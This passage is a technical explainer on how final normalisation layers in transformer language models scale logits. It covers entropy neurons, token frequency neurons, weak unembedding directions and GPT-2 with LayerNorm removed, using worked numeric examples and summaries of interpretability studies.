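Here *γ* holds the learned weights and *β* the learned constants, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, which Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), leaves out the mean and *β*:

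*RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x)*, where RMS(*x*) is the square root of the average squared coordinate.

The vector (3, 1, −1, 1) has mean 1 and standard deviation √2, so LayerNorm turns it into (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) before applying *γ* and *β*. Its RMS is √3, so RMSNorm turns it into (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). Both results have length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates. In general, the normalised stream has length √*d* before *γ* and *β* are applied, which is 27.7 in GPT-2 small, and only its direction varies.

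Most of the final LayerNorm is easy to account for. Multiplying *γ* into the unembedding gives the same logits, *β* adds the same amount to a token's logit in every text, and subtracting the mean removes one fixed direction from the residual stream. But LayerNorm also divides by the stream's standard deviation, and as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), neighbouring weights can't absorb this division because the standard deviation changes with the text.

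### How one write changes the logits

Let *r* be the final residual stream (with its mean already subtracted if the model uses LayerNorm), *s* the number that the normalisation divides by, and *uₜ* the unembedding row of token *t* with *γ* multiplied in. Leaving aside the constants from *β*, the token's logit is *uₜ · r / s*. Now a neuron in the last layer adds its output vector *w* with activation *a*, and the divisor changes from *s* to *s′*. The new logit is

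*(uₜ · r + a uₜ · w) / s′*

and the difference from the old one is

*change = a (uₜ · w) / s′ + (s/s′ − 1) × old logit*

The term *a (uₜ · w) / s′* is the neuron's fixed token list, scaled by its activation and divided by the new size of the residual stream. The rest of the expression is each existing logit multiplied by the same factor, *s/s′*.

The divisor is proportional to the length of *r*, so lengths are enough to work out examples. In each row below, the neuron's write has a length of 5:

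| Length of stream before | Direction of the write | Length after | Existing logits multiplied by | Write's own scores, compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At right angles to the stream | 11.2 | 0.894 | 100% |
| 10 | Same as the stream | 15 | 0.667 | 75% |
| 20 | At right angles to the stream | 20.6 | 0.970 | 54% |

When the vector a neuron adds is at right angles to a residual stream vector of length 10, one token's 3-logit lead over another shrinks to 2.68, before counting the neuron's direct effect on the logits. The odds in favour of the leading token fall from about 20 to 1 to about 15 to 1.

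When the write points in the same direction as the stream, the logits don't change. Normalisation shrinks the existing logits to two thirds, but the write is half as long as the old stream and has the same token profile, so it adds back the missing third. On a stream of length 20, the neuron's scores count for about half as much as on a stream of length 10, even with the same activation and output vector.

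The division never changes the ranking of the tokens, because *s′* is the same for all of them. They rank in the order of *uₜ · r + a uₜ · w*, exactly as they would without the division. If "tea" and "coffee" are tied before the neuron fires, its fixed scores alone decide which one moves ahead. (LayerNorm's constants are a small exception. They don't shrink with the other contributions, so they gain relative weight on a longer stream and could tip a close race.)

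A neuron that adds to one token's lead over another can still shrink that lead, because it also increases the divisor. Suppose "tea" leads "coffee" by 10 logits and the neuron would add 1 to that lead if the divisor stayed the same. With the factor of 0.894, the new lead is 0.894 × 11, or about 9.8, which makes "tea" slightly less probable relative to "coffee".

For small writes, the two parts combine into a simpler formula. If *r̂* is the stream's direction, a vector of length 1, then

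*change ≈ (a/s) uₜ · (w − (w · r̂) r̂)*

The bracket contains the output vector minus its part parallel to the stream. The normalisation therefore always removes a multiple of the logits the model already has. The formula leaves out the shrinking caused by a write at right angles to the stream. This shrinking grows with the square of the write's length. On a stream of length 10, a write of length 1 multiplies the existing logits by 0.995, and a write of length 5 multiplies them by 0.894.

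Attention and MLP layers usually read a normalised copy of the stream too, so a neuron's write slightly changes how strongly later layers read everything else. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the stream vector was nearly ten times as long at the first token of a text as at other tokens, so the same write there would change what later layers read by only about a tenth as much.

### Entropy neurons

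Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer have unusually long output vectors that barely change any token's logit relative to the others. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons because raising their activations changed the output's entropy (how evenly the model spreads probability over the tokens) more than raising other neurons' activations did. Training usually includes weight decay, which penalises large weights, so a long output vector that did nothing useful should have shrunk.

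*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that these neurons work by lengthening the stream. Suppose the stream has 8 units along directions that affect the logits and 6 along a direction that the unembedding ignores, for a total length of 10. If a neuron adds 6 more units along the ignored direction, the length grows to 14.4 and all logits shrink to 69% of their former size. A lead of 3 logits becomes 2.1, so odds of 20 to 1 become 8 to 1. If the neuron instead removed the original 6 units, the lead would grow to 3.75 and the odds to more than 40 to 1, though the neuron favours no token in either case.

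To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron's activation at its average over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how much the model's loss changed. They call this change the total effect. They then repeated the measurement with the LayerNorm divisor held at its original value, and they call that change the direct effect. (The term usually includes the effect of the final normalisation.) For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it.

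The ignored directions show up in the unembedding's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies each of a set of orthogonal directions. Stolfo and colleagues sorted GPT-2 Small's 768 singular values from largest to smallest and found a sharp drop to nearly zero around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the dozen or so directions after the drop. The architecture doesn't require this drop, since there are far more logits than directions.

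LLaMA2 7B also has entropy neurons, although it uses RMSNorm. Stolfo and colleagues treated the weakest 40 of its 4,096 directions as ignored and found a distinct group of last-layer neurons that write mainly into those 40. Fixing these neurons' activations at their averages changed the output's entropy considerably but rarely changed the top token.

About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect depended on the division in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% did in Pythia and Gemma 2B. These figures compare average absolute changes in the loss, so they give only a rough split. Dropout during training may explain part of the variation between models. Two versions of Pythia 160M differed only in dropout, and the one trained with it had smaller singular values, especially among the last ten or so.

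### When entropy neurons fire

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small works as a hedge. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above its average, the model did slightly better on tokens it had predicted correctly, but much worse on some where it was confidently wrong. In one text, for example, the model wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron fired and reduced the loss.

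Neuron 2378 also fires when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 tokens of web text and repeated them, so that the model could predict the second half by copying from the first. Holding the neuron's activation at its first-half average during the second half reduced the output's entropy by up to 70%. The reduction was at most 20% for naturally repeated phrases, so the artificial setting exaggerates the neuron's usual role.

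Some attention heads in GPT-2, called induction heads, continue repeated passages by looking up what came next the first time. When Stolfo and colleagues made the most important induction head attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, the activation stayed at about 8. The neuron seems to respond mostly to a general sign that the text is repeating, and much less to the particular tokens.

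This makes an entropy neuron one of the most widely shareable kinds of neuron. It reduces the lead of "otherapy" over other candidates in one text and of a repeated surname in another, even though its output vector contains neither. All these contexts require the same change, a less confident prediction, so they count as one sub-task. The neuron can't lower the model's confidence in one candidate while leaving its confidence in the others unchanged.

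Later studies have found similar neurons and directions in other models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base and post-trained models within each of the Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. If post-training changes a model's confidence, it probably does so by other means, or by changing when these neurons fire. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Only 0.4% of them were noticeably aligned with the unembedding's weakest directions, but some of those changed the output's entropy far more than random directions did. The study attributes this effect to RMSNorm.

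The connection with induction heads has also led to the more specific idea that entropy neurons help control how much a model copies from its prompt. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines this idea for prompts that contradict what the model learned in training.

### Weak directions can still decide between close candidates

A direction that barely moves the logits overall can still change the prediction. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" may be likely, and a small change in the difference between their logits can switch which one the model ranks higher. A direction that affected only this difference would hardly move the other tens of thousands of logits, so the unembedding would amplify it very little.

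Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. He replaced the part of the final stream in the weakest 5% of directions with its average over other texts, and compared this with random changes of the same length. He kept the divisor fixed, so none of the effect could come from changes in the stream's length. The changes in the weakest directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

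Individual texts varied a lot around the average. Depending on the model, the total change in the prediction was larger than the change from random changes in only 47% to 68% of texts, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the additional loss. As expected from the "cup" and "glass" example, 85% to 99% of the additional change in the prediction involved the two most likely tokens.

The common name for these directions, "null space", is therefore too strong, at least for the models Xu tested. A neuron that writes into them could lower the model's confidence by lengthening the stream and also directly favour one of two close candidates. This might be why the division explains less than half of the entropy neurons' effect in Pythia, though nobody seems to have tested this. Xu's 5% is a much wider band than the weakest 1% or so that Stolfo and colleagues used, and he did not test GPT-2,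 where the singular values drop sharply. His results don't contradict theirs, but a small effect on the logits doesn't show that a neuron only changes confidence.

### Token frequency neurons and an "uncertainty" dimension

A neuron can also change the model's confidence through its token list. When a model is uncertain about the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict each token in proportion to how common it is. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M that move the prediction towards or away from this fallback, and named them token frequency neurons. They found similar ones in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

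These neurons change each token's logit roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If a neuron adds 0.5 times the natural logarithm of each token's frequency, the odds of a token over one 100 times rarer rise by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10. To identify such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated the test while holding the logits' component along this frequency pattern at its original value. If the change in loss was much smaller the second time, much of the neuron's effect had come from shifting the prediction along the pattern.

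When neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M fires, the prediction moves closer to the overall token frequencies, even though the neuron's output vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model overpredicts common tokens on average, so suppressing them brings the prediction closer to their actual frequencies.

The same neuron can affect confidence in opposite ways. On ordinary text, a higher activation made the model less confident. On the artificially repeated text, preventing the activation from rising increased the entropy, so the neuron had been making the model more confident. This may be because suppressing common tokens flattens the prediction when a common token is the most likely, but sharpens it when a rare one is. The neuron's token list is the same in both cases, so its effect depends on the logits that the rest of the model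 has produced.

A later informal experiment suggests that a model can combine this frequency pattern with the effect of the final normalisation. The experiment covered the first 600 training steps of a GPT-2-sized model with a 768-dimensional stream. During training, dimension 275 developed so that a final stream pointing entirely in its negative direction would make the model predict roughly the overall token frequencies. Some neurons in the last MLP layer wrote strongly into this dimension, making it more negative when the text was ambiguous and less negative when the next token was clear.

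Because the normalised stream has a fixed length, a larger component along dimension 275 makes the other components smaller. A neuron that pushes dimension 275 further in the negative direction therefore both shifts the output towards common tokens and shrinks what other sources contribute to the logits. Two other dimensions had related roles, one mainly for the beginning of a document and the other for the middle of a word.

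The pattern seems to have arisen because " the" happened to be initialised with an extreme value in dimension 275. The model also had no output bias, which could have learned the token frequencies directly. The evidence comes from only one short training run, so it is unclear how common such dimensions are in fully trained models.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Removing the final normalisation tests whether a model needs it to turn fixed output vectors into good predictions. Baroni and colleagues removed the text-dependent division from every LayerNorm in all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the divisor with a fixed number, its average over many texts, and kept the other steps, which are linear. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, so they changed the LayerNorms one by one, fine-tuning the model in between, for a total of 300 to 800 training steps. They also added a training objective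 that favoured a similar stream size at every position.

The table shows the increase in loss compared with the better of two models that kept LayerNorm, the original and a version fine-tuned for the same number of steps:

| Model | Extra loss on the type of web text used for fine-tuning | Extra loss on more varied text, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.096 |
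| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.025 |

An extra loss of 0.1 raises perplexity by about 10%, so the models performed only slightly worse. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, which suggests that LayerNorm makes a small contribution that further training does not replace.

The filtering greatly affects the average loss, however. Baroni and colleagues excluded texts with tokens that never appear in the fine-tuning data, such as certain control characters. On unfiltered text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a few texts with enormous losses raised the average. Without a divisor that adapts to the text, nothing limits the logits when the residual stream vector becomes unusually large.

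Researchers often estimate a component's effect on a logit by multiplying its output by the unembedding and dividing by LayerNorm's original divisor, as if removing the component would not change the stream's size. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate, called direct logit attribution, with the effect of removing each attention head's output from the final stream and normalising again. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original GPT-2 Small (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% in the fine-tuned version with LayerNorm, and zero in the version without LayerNorm.

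A neuron's vocabulary projection is probably a better guide to its direct effect than the 49% error suggests, unless its output vector lies mostly in the weak directions or close to the direction of the stream. The 49% figure comes from attention heads, and it uses only the logit of the correct token, so it may include changes that are the same for every token and therefore don't affect the probabilities. The comparison by Stolfo and colleagues is more relevant to neurons, and it found no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons in the last layer.

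Removing LayerNorm also tests the explanation of entropy neurons. The same three neurons in GPT-2 Medium had unusually long output vectors and little effect on the logits in both the original model and the version without LayerNorm. Fixing their activations at their averages increased the loss in the original but made no difference in the version without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning alone, with LayerNorm kept, weakened their effect but did not eliminate it. Their output vectors were almost unchanged, so they must have stopped working because LayerNorm's division was missing.

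The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 2 to 3.4 percentage points. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the inactive entropy neurons account for all of this increase in overconfidence, because it seems too large. Other parts of the model may also have become less well calibrated without a normalised stream.

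The experiment shows that GPT-2 can learn to predict nearly as well without the text-dependent division. It is weaker evidence about how much the original models rely on that division, since fine-tuning let all the other weights adapt. Still, the small loss in prediction quality suggests that the final normalisation mainly adjusts confidence and isn't a major source of flexibility in what a fixed output vector can do. Baroni and colleagues tested only GPT-2, so it is an open question whether the same is true of larger and newer models.

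### Models that normalise the MLP's output

Some newer models normalise the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 do this instead of normalising the layer's input, while Gemma 2 and 3 normalise both. In these models, the size of a neuron's contribution to the residual stream depends on the other neurons in its layer as well as on its own activation.

Let *m = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …* be the sum of all the neurons' outputs. With RMSNorm, neuron *i* contributes

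*aᵢ (γ ⊙ wᵢ) / RMS(m)*

to the stream. The direction *γ ⊙ wᵢ* is still fixed. But RMS(*m*) is the same for all neurons in the layer and changes with the text, so every neuron that makes *m* longer reduces what the others write.

Suppose only two neurons fire, and their output vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. To keep the numbers simple, let the normalised output also have length 1:

| Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 | Length of the sum | Written by neuron 1 | Written by neuron 2 |
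|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 7.2 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

Neuron 1 has a larger effect on the normalised output when neuron 2 is inactive, even if neuron 1's activation is the same. If neuron 1 is the only active neuron, doubling its activation doesn't change the output, and only the sign matters. In a real layer, hundreds of neurons may be active at once, so the size of each activation still matters, but only relative to the others.

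Two neurons can still cancel the unwanted parts of each other's outputs, because the normalisation multiplies both by the same number. Separating sub-tasks by the size of a write becomes less reliable, since a strong activation may write no more when the layer's other neurons are strongly active than a weak one does when they are mostly inactive. Removing a neuron also changes how much every other neuron in its layer writes. In the example with activations of 3 and 4, removing neuron 2 increases neuron 1's write from 0.6 to 1, although neuron 1's activation is still 3.

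Ignoring this normalisation can cause large errors. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, added up the contributions of the embedding, the attention heads and the MLP layers in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct along a direction linked to refusing requests. The sum should have equalled the amount present in the residual stream, but it was 3.05 times as large because the calculation had left out the normalisation of each layer's output. Multiplying every contribution by *γ* and dividing it by the layer's RMS at that token brought the ratio to 0.9999.

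The correction also raised the MLP layers' apparent share of the total from 23% to 38%. The factor of three applies to one direction in one model, so it can't serve as a general correction. For a single neuron in such a model, the vocabulary projection of *γ ⊙ wᵢ* still gives the relative scores of its tokens. Finding how much the neuron adds to a logit in a particular text requires running the model and measuring the entire layer's output.
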